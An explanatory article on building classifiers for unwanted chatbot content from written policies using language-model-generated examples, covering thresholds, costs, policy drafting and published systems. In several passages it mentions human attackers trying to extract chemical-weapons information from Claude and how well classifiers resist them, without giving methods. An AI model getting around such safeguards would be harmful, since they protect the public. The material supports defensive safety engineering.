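# Training a classifier for unwanted content from a written description, using examples generated by language models

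## What it means to turn a written rule into a classifier

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that estimates which of several categories a piece of text belongs to. Companies that run AI chatbots use classifiers to catch text they do not want their systems to receive or produce, and technical papers often call these classifiers guard models or guardrails. Developers have usually built them by collecting thousands of real texts, having people label each as acceptable or not, and training a model on those labels. A newer method starts from a plain-language description of what the organisation forbids and has a large language model write the example texts. The best-known case is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which the AI company Anthropic built to protect its Claude models.

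A policy is a written description of what an assistant must not write and what it may. An invented example for a company's general-purpose chat assistant is: "The assistant may explain health facts but must not advise a person what to do about their own health." Real companies have similar rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar customers from offering AI tools that give "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan Chase that tests its method on two of the bank's own applications, gives the example of a bank's chatbot that must be respectful and never give financial advice. A ready-made filter for hate speech or violence can't enforce rules like these, because a sentence such as "You can safely double the dose tonight" breaks the health rule without being hateful or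 violent.

The task starts with only a few sentences of policy and perhaps a handful of unlabelled texts. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, built classifiers for nearly the same rule, the detection of health advice, from a task description and 20 unlabelled passages. Both work at the company Plurai, and they have published their code. The resulting model must give any message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the policy, including messages on unrelated subjects, such as train times, and kinds of messages that nobody anticipated.

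### Labels, scores and the threshold

A label is the right answer for one text, here either "violating" or "allowed". One of Mazza and Levi's examples is a reply that explains what a vaccine adjuvant is (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response) and how it works in flu vaccines. The label is "allowed" because the reader learns a fact and gets no instruction. One of the two language models that checked this label at first classified the reply as health advice, and changed its classification only in a second round.

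A training set is a collection of texts with their labels. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, until violating texts get high scores and allowed texts low ones. A score is not yet a decision, though. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. Suppose a finished classifier scores 20 of the assistant's messages, and a careful human reader has found that ten of them break the health rule and ten do not:

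| Score | Violating | Allowed | One message from this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5 | 0 | "Stop the tablets for three days and see how you feel." (violating) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3 | 1 | "Ibuprofen can irritate an empty stomach." (allowed) |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1 | 2 | "Metformin lowers blood sugar." (allowed) |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 | 2 | "In your place I'd give it another week." (violating) |
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 5 | "The heart has four chambers." (allowed) |

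With the threshold at 0.7, the classifier flags eight of the ten violating messages, a true-positive rate of 80%, and one of the ten allowed messages, a false-positive rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches a ninth violating message but increases the false-positive rate to 30%. Raising it to 0.9 eliminates the false positives but misses half the violating messages. No threshold gets all 20 right, because the remark about waiting another week scored lower than the one about ibuprofen.

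Both kinds of error cause problems. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, and users with everyday questions about lab results or symptoms were switched to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The even split in the table also makes the classifier look better than it would in use, where breaches can be much rarer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, reports self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled. If breaches of the health rule were equally rare, a million messages would contain 400 of them. A classifier that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of allowed messages, as above, would catch 320 breaches and wrongly flag almost 100,000 allowed messages,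 or about 300 false alarms for every breach caught. This is why Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against treating 0.5 as a natural threshold when one category is much rarer than the other. Working systems need far lower false-positive rates. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that the company's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, which would be about 500 in the same million messages.

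### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the user's message before the assistant answers, while an output classifier reads the assistant's reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier that the company Astroware AI released for anyone to download. Depending on the classifier's output, an application can allow the request, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it for review.

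The health rule is about what the assistant writes, so the output is the natural place to enforce it. A user who asks "Should I stop taking my blood pressure tablets?" has broken no rule, and the assistant can answer within the rule by explaining what the tablets do. "What does metformin do?" looks harmless, but the reply might explain the drug and then tell the reader to double the dose. An input classifier would have to predict the reply from the request. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, present Astroware's output classifier, which is also free to download. Because the request is an unreliable guide to the reply, they label each reply on its own content. Their classifier produces a new score with every token (a word or piece of a word), so the application can cut the reply off partway. A classifier that waits for the full reply either delays it or scores it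 after the user has read it.

A classifier that reads only the reply can't properly judge an answer like "Yes, twice a day is fine," because its meaning depends on the question. Anthropic's newer system uses a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. In the company's tests with human attackers, this cut successful attacks by more than half, but it required 50% more computation until further changes reduced the amount needed.

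The text doesn't have to come from an AI system. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of a free classification model, mentions a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. A patients' forum could use something like the health rule for its members' posts, but would have to rewrite it because the current rule is about an assistant, and people go to the forum to tell each other what worked for them.

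### Why collected examples fall short

The obvious source of training texts is the service's own records, and the main difficulty is that unwanted texts are rare in them. Self-harm comes up in 0.04% of OpenAI's prompts, so someone reading them at random would have to read about 1.25 million to find 500 examples. Later reports also describe such content as rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls the mental-health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", and MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report* says that roughly 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. A service that already has a classifier can shorten the search by using it to pick which texts people should label. When Markov and colleagues did this, the share of self-harm texts rose from 0.09% in a random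 sample to 1.85%.

Real violations of the health rule may be more common than violations of most rules. People often ask chatbots about their symptoms, and an assistant that hasn't yet been restricted probably gives advice fairly often. Someone would still have to find those replies, label them, and handle the users' medical details.

Published datasets avoid the search, but their labels follow another organisation's policy. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out that talk of dating may be fine in a product for adults and unacceptable in one for children. They work at the gaming platform Roblox, whose 25 categories of unwanted content include soliciting donations and directing users off the platform, which general safety datasets mostly ignore. Mazza and Levi tested on a dataset close to the health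 rule, with 3,400 passages that contain health advice and 2,256 that do not. Those labels record only whether a passage contains health advice. "Adults should have a flu vaccine every autumn" plausibly counts as advice there, but it may not count as advising *a person* about *their own* health, and a company that used the labels would be adopting someone else's decision about such cases.

The mismatch can make a classifier perform much worse. Markov and colleagues measured their classifiers with a summary score that reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every violating text above every allowed one. On real OpenAI traffic, a classifier trained on public data alone scored 0.063 for self-harm. After the team added curated synthetic texts and 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic, it scored 0.621, and nearly all of the gain came with the real traffic. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's prompts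 were much longer than the public texts, many of which came from Wikipedia or Twitter.

Finally, a new rule has no record of past violations to train on. Lakara and colleagues had logs full of harmless queries and a definition written by the people responsible for the application, but they lacked violating examples. For one classifier, they took 500 harmless queries from the logs and had a language model write 500 violating ones. Markov and colleagues had done much the same with OpenAI's GPT-3 to start their self-harm category. But once they had a large, well-labelled set of real texts, adding twice as many unchecked generated ones made the classifier worse. Language models write far better now than GPT-3 did, but the finding still suggests using generated examples where an organisation lacks data, rather than adding them to good data it already has.

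### From the policy to a working classifier

Someone first expands the rule into a policy detailed enough to settle awkward cases, such as whether "most adults need seven hours of sleep" counts as advice. A language model, the generator, is given the policy and a target label and writes a matching text, called a synthetic example. This might be a reply that tells a user to skip a dose, or one that explains what the dose does. Generators often write texts that don't match the target label, so a second language model, the judge model, checks each example against the policy, and the developer rewrites or discards any that are mislabeled. The remaining examples become the training set for the classifier, which is usually much smaller than the generator because it has to process every message that passes through the service. The developer sets a threshold, tests the classifier (preferably on texts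 that people wrote), studies its mistakes, and then adds examples or amends the policy and trains again.

The process works reasonably well, at least on health advice. Mazza and Levi gave the policy to Qwen2.5-14B, a freely available language model of moderate size, and asked it to judge 200 passages from the existing collection. It was right on 60% of them, and on 85% after training on 1,000 synthetic examples. Anthropic followed the later part of the loop when it repaired its biology classifier in August 2026. Staff rewrote the policy to spell out benign uses, prepared new training data from it, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In the company's own testing, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

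### Two difficulties that recur

A rule of a few sentences can describe an enormous number of possible texts. With 300 medical conditions, 20 decisions a person might face about each (start a drug, stop it, wait, see someone) and 10 tones of voice, the health rule covers 60,000 combinations in one language, even before the wording varies. Mazza and Levi trained on 1,000 examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides a much wider policy into 2,940 subcategories and assembles about 1.26 million texts, still a small fraction of what people might type. Without further guidance, a generator also doesn't spread its examples evenly over the possible texts, because it tends towards mode collapse, repeating a few typical outputs.

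The other difficulty is that a classifier trained this way learns only from the examples. OpenAI writes that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the texts under each label have in common. If all the violating examples, and only those, happen to contain "you should", the classifier can score perfectly in training by looking for those two words. It will then miss a violation worded differently, such as "In your place I'd give it another week." Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a serious case, in which a classifier meant to judge replies had learned to judge the prompts instead.

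Mazza and Levi's results may show the same problem. Their trained Qwen model was right on 98% of test passages written by a language model, but on only 85% of those from the existing collection. Some of that gap may come from the collection defining advice differently, but some probably arises because the classifier learned patterns in the generator's writing better than it learned the rule. The company with the health rule can reword it in a minute, for instance to let the assistant tell people to call an ambulance, but the classifier will keep flagging those replies until someone retrains it on examples of the exception.

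## Choosing between a prompted model, a model that reads any policy and a trained classifier

A company can avoid this retraining by using a model that reads the policy along with each message. It can give both texts to a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask whether the message breaks the policy. A policy-reading classifier takes the same two texts but is usually smaller, because its developers trained it only for this task. A trained classifier needs only the message, because it has already been trained to apply one specific policy.

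### How the options differ in use

To check the reply "In your place I'd give it another week" with a prompted model, the company sends the model those eight words and perhaps a page of policy. The model might write a paragraph about whether "in your place" amounts to advice before answering "violating". A trained classifier processes only the eight words and returns a score such as 0.4.

Vendors of large models charge for input and output tokens, so a long policy makes every check more expensive. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Checking 4,000 Bluesky posts, some with images, cost $17 to $63 with GPT-5.6 and $26 to $49 with Gemini 3.5, or between 0.4 and 1.6 cents a post. The cost rose as the researchers put more of the policy into the prompt.

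When the policy changes, a company that uses a prompted model or a policy-reading classifier only has to edit the text, and the new wording applies from the next message. A trained classifier needs new examples and retraining before it can apply the change. The company should still test edited text before using it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoPE* that prompted models can give inconsistent answers after minor changes in phrasing, so an edit to the policy about ambulances might change decisions about vaccines.

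The options also differ in how much moving the score threshold changes their decisions. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta found, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, that once a model has written out its reasoning, its answer is often already settled, so the scores bunch near 0 and 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 then changes few decisions. The team got a better spread by running the model several times on each message and averaging the scores. The benefit levelled off at about four runs, which take roughly four times the computation of one.

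### Accuracy on a single policy

Mazza and Levi compared all three options on health advice and three other tasks. Two of these concern rules for a customer-service assistant, which must give a set reply when a user repeats the same message three times and must not disclose an employee's GPS location. The third is to check whether an AI agent's research plan follows its instructions. For each task, they trained small models on 1,000 synthetic examples, which GPT-5-mini wrote and then checked in a staged debate. The table gives the share of texts that each model classified correctly in human-labelled test sets of 112 to 200 texts per task.

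| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, policy-reading | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
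| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Training improved the small models a lot. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B scored close to chance on three of the four tasks, and afterwards it scored at least 0.85 on all four.

The comparison with the best prompted models is much closer. The claim in the paper's abstract that small models trained this way "consistently outperform" leading commercial models is too strong. The trained Qwen2.5-14B is slightly behind GPT-5-mini on repetition and privacy, ties with it on plans, and ties with GPT-4.1 on health advice. The trained GPT-4.1-nano matches or beats every prompted model, but some of the gaps are tiny. The test has 158 repetition dialogues, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.93 is one or two dialogues.

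A safer reading is that 1,000 synthetic examples brought a small model up to roughly the level of the best prompted model in the test. But which prompted model is best depends on the task. GPT-5-mini led the prompted models on three tasks but scored only 0.73 on health advice, where a company that had chosen it for its results on the other three would have done better with the trained 3B model (one with three billion weights).

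GPT-5-mini's poor result there is odd because it also wrote the examples from which Qwen2.5-14B learned to reach 0.85. This may be because writing a clear example on request is easier than judging an arbitrary text. The debate also removed or rewrote examples on which the judges couldn't agree, whereas a model being tested has to classify every text, including doubtful ones.

Mazza and Levi simply gave the prompted models the task policy, and a developer who revised the prompt after studying the errors could probably have closed some of the gap. The test also included only one policy-reading model besides gpt-oss-safeguard. This was Glider, a small general-purpose evaluation model that scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Mazza and Levi's company, Plurai, works on guardrails and so has an interest in the result.

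On a harder test, Anthropic also found that trained classifiers did better than a prompted model. In 2025 it measured how well classifiers stopped attempts to get chemical-weapons information out of Claude, including kinds of attempt absent from the training data. It compared classifiers made by training Claude 3.5 Haiku with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted in three ways: with instructions alone ("zero-shot"), with a request to reason first, and with 32 labelled examples from the training data ("32-shot").

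The trained classifiers performed better than all three alternatives. More than 95% of the attempts failed with the classifiers in place. They also caused the smallest rise in refusals of ordinary conversations (0.38 percentage points) and added the least to the cost of running Claude (23.7%). Adding examples to Sonnet's prompt improved its results but made the prompt longer, and Sonnet still didn't match the smaller trained model.

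Most of the saving came from the size of the model. Anthropic assumed that it could store and reuse the fixed part of a prompt, so the prompted and trained classifiers processed almost the same number of tokens. Only the version that reasoned before answering produced noticeably more tokens, around 230 to 250 per check.

These results may not carry over to a company with a milder rule. Anthropic trained on far more data than Mazza and Levi's 1,000 examples, and it was defending a policy that some people try hard to get around. Few users will spend days trying to get an assistant to tell them to skip a tablet, so resistance to attack is a weaker reason to train a classifier for the health rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024, so a current model might do better with the same prompt.

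### Classifiers that read any policy

OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard as a free download in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so a developer can see which part of the policy led to a wrong answer and reword it. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for the model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

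OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run easily on everything that passes through a large platform. For its own services, OpenAI uses a related internal tool, and in some areas a small, fast classifier first selects the messages that need a closer look. Even so, this kind of safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computation in some recent launches.

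CoPE is a smaller model, with nine billion weights, from the start-up Zentropi, which is developing a content-classification platform and gives the model itself away. It answers with a single token, 0 or 1, and writes no reasoning. To make its answers depend on the policy, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on the same texts under policies that contradict each other. For example, "Adults should have a flu vaccine every autumn" would violate a policy against all health recommendations, but not one that only forbids advising a person about their own health. A model that has only learned to recognize typical health advice will give the same answer under both policies, so it will get one of them wrong.

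The team compared CoPE with GPT-4o using F1, which combines the true-positive rate (also called recall) with precision, the share of flagged texts that actually violate the policy. F1 is high only when both are high. CoPE scored 91% on hate speech against GPT-4o's 87%, and both scored 88% on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE's score was lower, at 73%, but GPT-4o scored 30%. The test policies were new to CoPE, but they covered the same seven subjects as its training, which did not include health advice. The team tested only in English, and only with policies clear enough for independent readers to agree on nearly every text.

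The practical attraction is speed. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026), Zentropi co-founder Willner describes building a classifier for requests to undress people in photographs. It took him about an hour, half of it spent on edge cases, although he had not yet tested it on a second set of data. He also argues that general-purpose models tend to classify texts in line with their own safety training. For instance, a prompted assistant trained to treat "drink plenty of water" as harmless might let it through even if it counts as advice under the company's policy.

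*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested its classifier on unfamiliar policies by using instructions from IFEval, a public test of whether models follow directions about how to write an answer. When the classifier found a violation in another model's answer, it explained the problem and the other model rewrote the answer. This raised the other model's score to 63.8%. Mazza and Levi took their repetition and privacy rules from DynaGuard's test data but did not test DynaGuard itself.

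The French developer Mistral released another small model of this kind in July 2026. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with three billion weights that reads the policy as a yes-or-no question. For the health rule, the question might be "Does this reply advise a person what to do about their own health?" The model's score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This takes one token and no written reasoning, and the company can apply a threshold to the score.

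To test classifiers on unfamiliar policies, Mistral drew up 52 narrow categories of harm, separately from those used in training, and had language models write texts in pairs. One text in each pair fits the category being tested, and the other fits a neighbouring category. A classifier asked about physical violence, for example, should flag a beating but not a kidnapping. Mistral's Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B reached 94.1%. Nemotron-3.5-Safety, which has four billion weights, scored 91.8%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Both higher-scoring models reason before they answer, which makes them slower to run.

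The test is weaker evidence of how well Shieldstral would apply a rule like the one on health advice. Ten of the test's 12 broad classes have a rough counterpart in Shieldstral's training data, and each test policy is a single question about a widely recognised harm. A company's policy might run to a page and include exceptions for ambulances and general recommendations.

Most classifiers that read a policy have learned from material generated by language models. Mistral used language models to write about 4.4 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training samples, many in contrasting pairs. Adding these samples raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a development test, although the same language models had written that test. DynaGuard learned from a mix of existing safety data and synthetic violations of many policies. CoPE learned from existing texts, but a language model reworded its policies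 and a tool based on GPT-4 supplied most of the labels. OpenAI's internal tool is an exception because it first learned to match the judgments of human experts.

A company that uses a model built to read any policy still depends on generated examples in most cases. The model's developer has spread those examples over many policies, and the company can't easily tell whether any of those policies resemble its own.

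### Comparisons by researchers who sell neither kind

Majumdar and colleagues labelled the 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave several models the site's policy. On 1,000 posts chosen at random, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, although nearly half the posts it flagged did not break the policy. The free model Gemma 4 reached 0.52 and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41. Bluesky's existing system, which combines a commercial classifier with human moderators, scored 0.22 because it missed most of the violating posts. These scores are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy.

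When the policy gave only short definitions of each category, the models flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. Replacing the policy with examples of past decisions worked almost as well for Gemini (F1 of 0.59), but took about three times as much money and time.

The study also included Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on its own fixed list of harms. It scored 0.14, while the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. This is a good reason not to rely on a prompt to adapt a classifier trained for one policy to another.

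Training on the right policy can still work well. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of earlier work, cites SLM-Mod, which tested models on 150,000 Reddit comments. Small models trained for the task beat larger prompted ones by an average of 11.5% in accuracy and 25.7% in recall, though with somewhat lower precision. Neither of these studies tested a classifier trained on generated examples for a new policy, so the best evidence here on that choice still comes from Plurai and Anthropic.

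Liu and colleagues at Meta combined the approaches on three of the company's own moderation tasks. They kept the policy in the prompt and also adjusted the model's weights with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A few hundred examples often did as well as tens of thousands with ordinary training. That could help a company with few reliable labels, since getting from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months at Meta. But the resulting model still has to read the policy and reason about every message, so each check takes a fair amount of computation.

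### When training pays for itself

Training costs money up front and saves a little on every message afterwards. The break-even volume is the fixed cost divided by the saving per message. Suppose it costs $500 to generate the examples and train the classifier, a prompted call costs $0.001, and a call to the small trained model costs $0.00005:

$500 ÷ ($0.001 − $0.00005) ≈ 526,000 messages

An assistant that sends 10,000 replies a day would reach that number in about 53 days. All of these costs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them:

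| Change to the example | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| None | 526,000 |
| A prompted call costs 1 cent, within the range for the Bluesky posts | 50,000 |
| Building the classifier costs $5,000, because it includes staff time | 5.3 million |
| The alternative is a policy-reading classifier at $0.0002 a message | 3.3 million |

The last row matters most for a company that can run its own models. Much of the saving comes from using a small model instead of a large one, and a small classifier that reads any policy already provides that part of the saving.

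Retraining the classifier after each policy change adds to its cost. If each round costs $100, the classifier has to process another 105,000 messages before the savings cover it. A company that revises its rule every week and sends 10,000 replies a day would process only 70,000 messages between revisions, so its savings would never cover the cost of retraining.

The cost of $0.00005 a message also depends on keeping the machine busy. If the company rents a graphics processor for $1 an hour, it has to check 20,000 messages an hour to reach that cost. At 10,000 messages a day, the same machine costs $0.0024 a message, more than twice the price of the prompted call. A small service would need to share the hardware or pay a vendor for each message.

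### Which conditions favour which option

A prompted model suits a new rule, or one that still changes often, on a service with modest traffic. The company can start the same day and needs no hardware or training data. But each reply is somewhat delayed, and the company has to send its users' conversations to the vendor unless it can run a large model itself.

A policy-reading classifier makes more sense for an organisation with many policies. A firm that runs assistants for fifty clients, each with different rules, would otherwise have to train and maintain fifty classifiers. These models are also useful when messages must stay on the company's own servers, which may be the case for patients' questions. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or subtle kinds of harm where developers have few examples and care more about a well-explained label than a fast one.

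Training a classifier is worthwhile when the rule is stable, there are millions of messages to check, and each reply has to be checked as it appears on the screen. Anthropic's evidence suggests that a trained classifier is also the better choice if people are likely to attack the system.

The company with the health rule would probably do best to start with a prompted model while its lawyers are still debating how the rule applies to ambulances and flu vaccines. If the policy then stays the same for a couple of months and the assistant is sending tens of thousands of replies a day, the company can train a classifier and compare it with the prompted model on the same replies before switching.

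## Writing the policy so that examples can be generated from it

A company has to settle what its rule means before it generates examples to train a classifier. The health rule, a single sentence, allows health facts and forbids advice to a person about their own health. People can work with a rule like that for years and argue about the hard cases as they come up, but a generator writing 1,000 examples will reach the hard cases almost at once, and every example needs one of two labels.

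### What one sentence leaves open

The rule gives no clear answer, or the wrong one, in at least five situations:

- "Metformin upsets some people's stomachs if they take it without food" is a fact, but many readers will treat it as an instruction to eat first.
- "Press hard on the wound and call an ambulance" is advice about the reader's own health, yet the company would want the assistant to give it.
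- A user mentions that their doctor told them to halve the dose. The assistant might simply repeat this, or it might write "Most doctors would tell you to halve it."
- "Give the dog half a tablet" is medical advice, but the dog's health is not the user's own.
- On the same literal reading, the rule permits "Give your daughter half a tablet," which the company surely wants to stop.

If the policy doesn't settle these cases, the generator will probably label them inconsistently. It might label first aid "violating" in one example and "allowed" in the next, leaving the classifier no consistent rule to learn. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, IBM Research, 2026) also warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples produces texts that reflect its own safety training rather than the organisation's policy.

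Human labellers also fill gaps in a policy with their own views. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), 60 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 used detailed guidelines, another had only a short definition of hate speech, and the third gave their personal opinions. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines, 0.15 with the short definition and 0.20 for personal opinion, so the short definition didn't improve agreement. Hate speech probably provokes stronger personal views than health advice does, so a one-sentence health rule might produce slightly more agreement.

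Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote the policies for their CoPE model in a fixed format: a definition, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. A first draft of the health rule could use the same format, starting with the definition "A reply breaks this policy if it tells the user, openly or by implication, what to do about their own health or the health of a person in their care."

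| Label | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Starting, stopping, changing or combining medicines | "Stop the tablets for three days and see how you feel." |
| Forbidden | Whether to wait or seek care | "In your place I'd give it another week." |
| Forbidden | Treatment at home, including diet, sleep and exercise | "Cut out dairy and the rash should clear." |
| Forbidden | Advice attributed to someone else | "Most doctors would tell you to halve it." |
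| Allowed | Facts about the body, illnesses and medicines | "Ibuprofen can irritate an empty stomach." |
| Allowed | Recommendations for a whole population | "Adults should have a flu vaccine every autumn." |
| Allowed | Emergency calls and standard first aid | "Press hard on the wound and call an ambulance." |
| Allowed | Repeating what the user says their own doctor told them | "So your doctor has asked you to halve the dose." |
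| Allowed | Advice about animals | "Give the dog half a tablet." |

Some of these decisions go beyond the original sentence. The draft now covers children, and it allows first aid, which the original wording forbids. The company might also dislike the advice about the dog, but it would need a separate rule to prohibit that advice.

CoPE's policies use only criteria that a reader can check in the text itself, which excludes anything that depends on whether a claim is true or what the author intended. The same restriction makes sense here. For example, a classifier can apply a ban on telling people to change a medication dose just by reading the reply, but to apply a ban on "dangerous advice" it would need to know medicine and the patient's history.

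### Why the policy needs a list of what is allowed

More than half of the draft describes things the assistant may say. The constitution that Anthropic published for its chemical-weapons classifiers gives even more of its space to allowed content. The forbidden side is a short list of topics, limited to chemicals that an international treaty controls. The allowed side has three groups. The first is ordinary chemistry, such as the uses of common medicines or the chemistry of baking. The second is harmful topics outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, which this classifier isn't meant to catch. The third is everyday requests, such as help with a film review. Some of the everyday entries reuse words from the forbidden side in a harmless setting, such as "scaling up production" in agriculture.

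Anthropic tested how much the allowed list contributes by retraining its classifiers with all or part of it missing. It first removed all the examples generated from the list but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless texts. With thresholds set to keep false positives low, the classifiers were over 40% more robust against attacks when trained with the generated examples than without them. Anthropic then removed one of the three groups at a time. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both the input and output classifiers.

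Descriptions of allowed texts help to catch forbidden ones because they make a lower threshold possible. Take the 20 scored messages in the earlier example, and suppose that the company will accept one false alarm among the ten allowed messages. It then has to set the threshold at 0.7, and it catches eight of the ten violations. Now suppose it adds a category for facts about medicines and retrains, and the remarks about ibuprofen and metformin drop to scores below 0.3. Only one allowed message still scores above 0.5, so the company can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch a ninth violation without adding any violating examples. Anthropic suggests much the same explanation for its own result.

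In the first experiment, removing the list also removed a lot of training data, so part of the gain may have come from having more harmless examples of any kind. The second experiment makes it more likely that the variety matters, but both experiments cover only one subject and only deliberate attacks.

Still, the three groups are a useful check on the health draft, which has only the first group, texts about health that give no forbidden advice. To match Anthropic's second group, it needs advice unrelated to health, such as "Sell the shares before April" or "Add the salt last." Without such examples in the training set, the classifier could learn that any recommendation is a violation. The draft also needs everyday replies about train times and film reviews. Preliminary tests at Anthropic suggest that the list should keep growing, since false positives fell when the company added allowed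 categories that an earlier version of the classifier had tended to flag.

### How finely to divide the categories

Anthropic's constitution fits on about two pages. The policy in *HaloGuard 1.0* covers many more subjects and consists of 46 structured, machine-readable files. Twenty-nine describe forbidden conduct, and 17 describe ordinary allowed subjects such as programming or creative writing. The files are divided into 490 categories, which are divided further into the 2,940 subcategories that the generator works from.

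Each file on a forbidden use also describes the most similar allowed uses. The file has one of four risk tiers, which determine how much room it leaves for legitimate use. Chemical weapons are in the "critical" tier, which leaves little room, while drugs and fraud are in the "moderate" tier, which leaves much more.

Each forbidden subcategory then lists the words it shares with legitimate texts and the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the likely confusions include fire investigation and fire-science teaching. Astroware uses these confusions to write matching allowed examples and varies the form of each text across a grid of styles.

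One of the 29 forbidden files covers regulated professional advice, and general medical information is on the allowed side, so Astroware has drawn a line much like the health rule's. Its files describe what users ask for, though, and the health rule needs entries about replies. An invented entry in the same format might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk tier | Moderate |
| Category | Starting, stopping, changing or combining medicines |
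| Subcategory | Telling the user to stop a prescribed medicine |
| Shared words | "stop", "come off", "withdrawal" |
| Likely confusions | Explaining what withdrawal is; explaining why doctors reduce some medicines slowly; reporting that a manufacturer has withdrawn a product |

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives several arguments for such fine divisions. A list of subcategories helps prevent mode collapse, because the generator has to write about each one in turn. A narrow category also has an obvious harmless counterpart. The allowed text closest to "telling the user to stop a prescribed medicine" is much easier to name than the allowed text closest to "medical advice". When the finished classifier makes mistakes, developers can see which subcategory they fall in. Other organisations can match narrow categories to their own policies more easily than broad ones. These arguments are plausible, but the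 benchmark scores reflect Astroware's whole method and don't show how much the fine categories contributed.

The divisions are used only to build and check the data. The classifier outputs one of 75 labels, which the application reduces to "safe" or "unsafe".

Astroware acknowledges three risks. The first is sparse cells, which are subcategories with too few examples for the classifier to learn from. Its 1.26 million texts average about 430 per subcategory, or only about nine in each of its 46 languages if spread evenly. To compensate, Astroware sets a target number of examples for each subcategory and repeats examples from those that have too few. The second risk is that neighbouring subcategories have inconsistent boundaries, which the lists of confusions and the risk tiers are meant to prevent. The third is label noise, or wrong labels, which narrower distinctions make more likely. To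 limit it, Astroware uses just two labels and has a judge model check the examples.

For a small project, sparse cells are the most pressing of these. If the company generates 500 violating examples, each forbidden subcategory would get 20 if there are 25 subcategories, but only two if there are 250. The health policy probably needs a few dozen subcategories at most.

### A format that lawyers can edit

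IBM's format is simpler. Each entry describes one risk and has two lists, in ordinary English, of what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant asked about alcohol. Where adults may legally drink, the entry on under-age drinking forbids ways around age checks but allows the assistant to state the legal age. Where alcohol is banned, the policy forbids any information about alcoholic drinks, including recipes, but allows the assistant to suggest alternatives. IBM offers the format and its tools for free.

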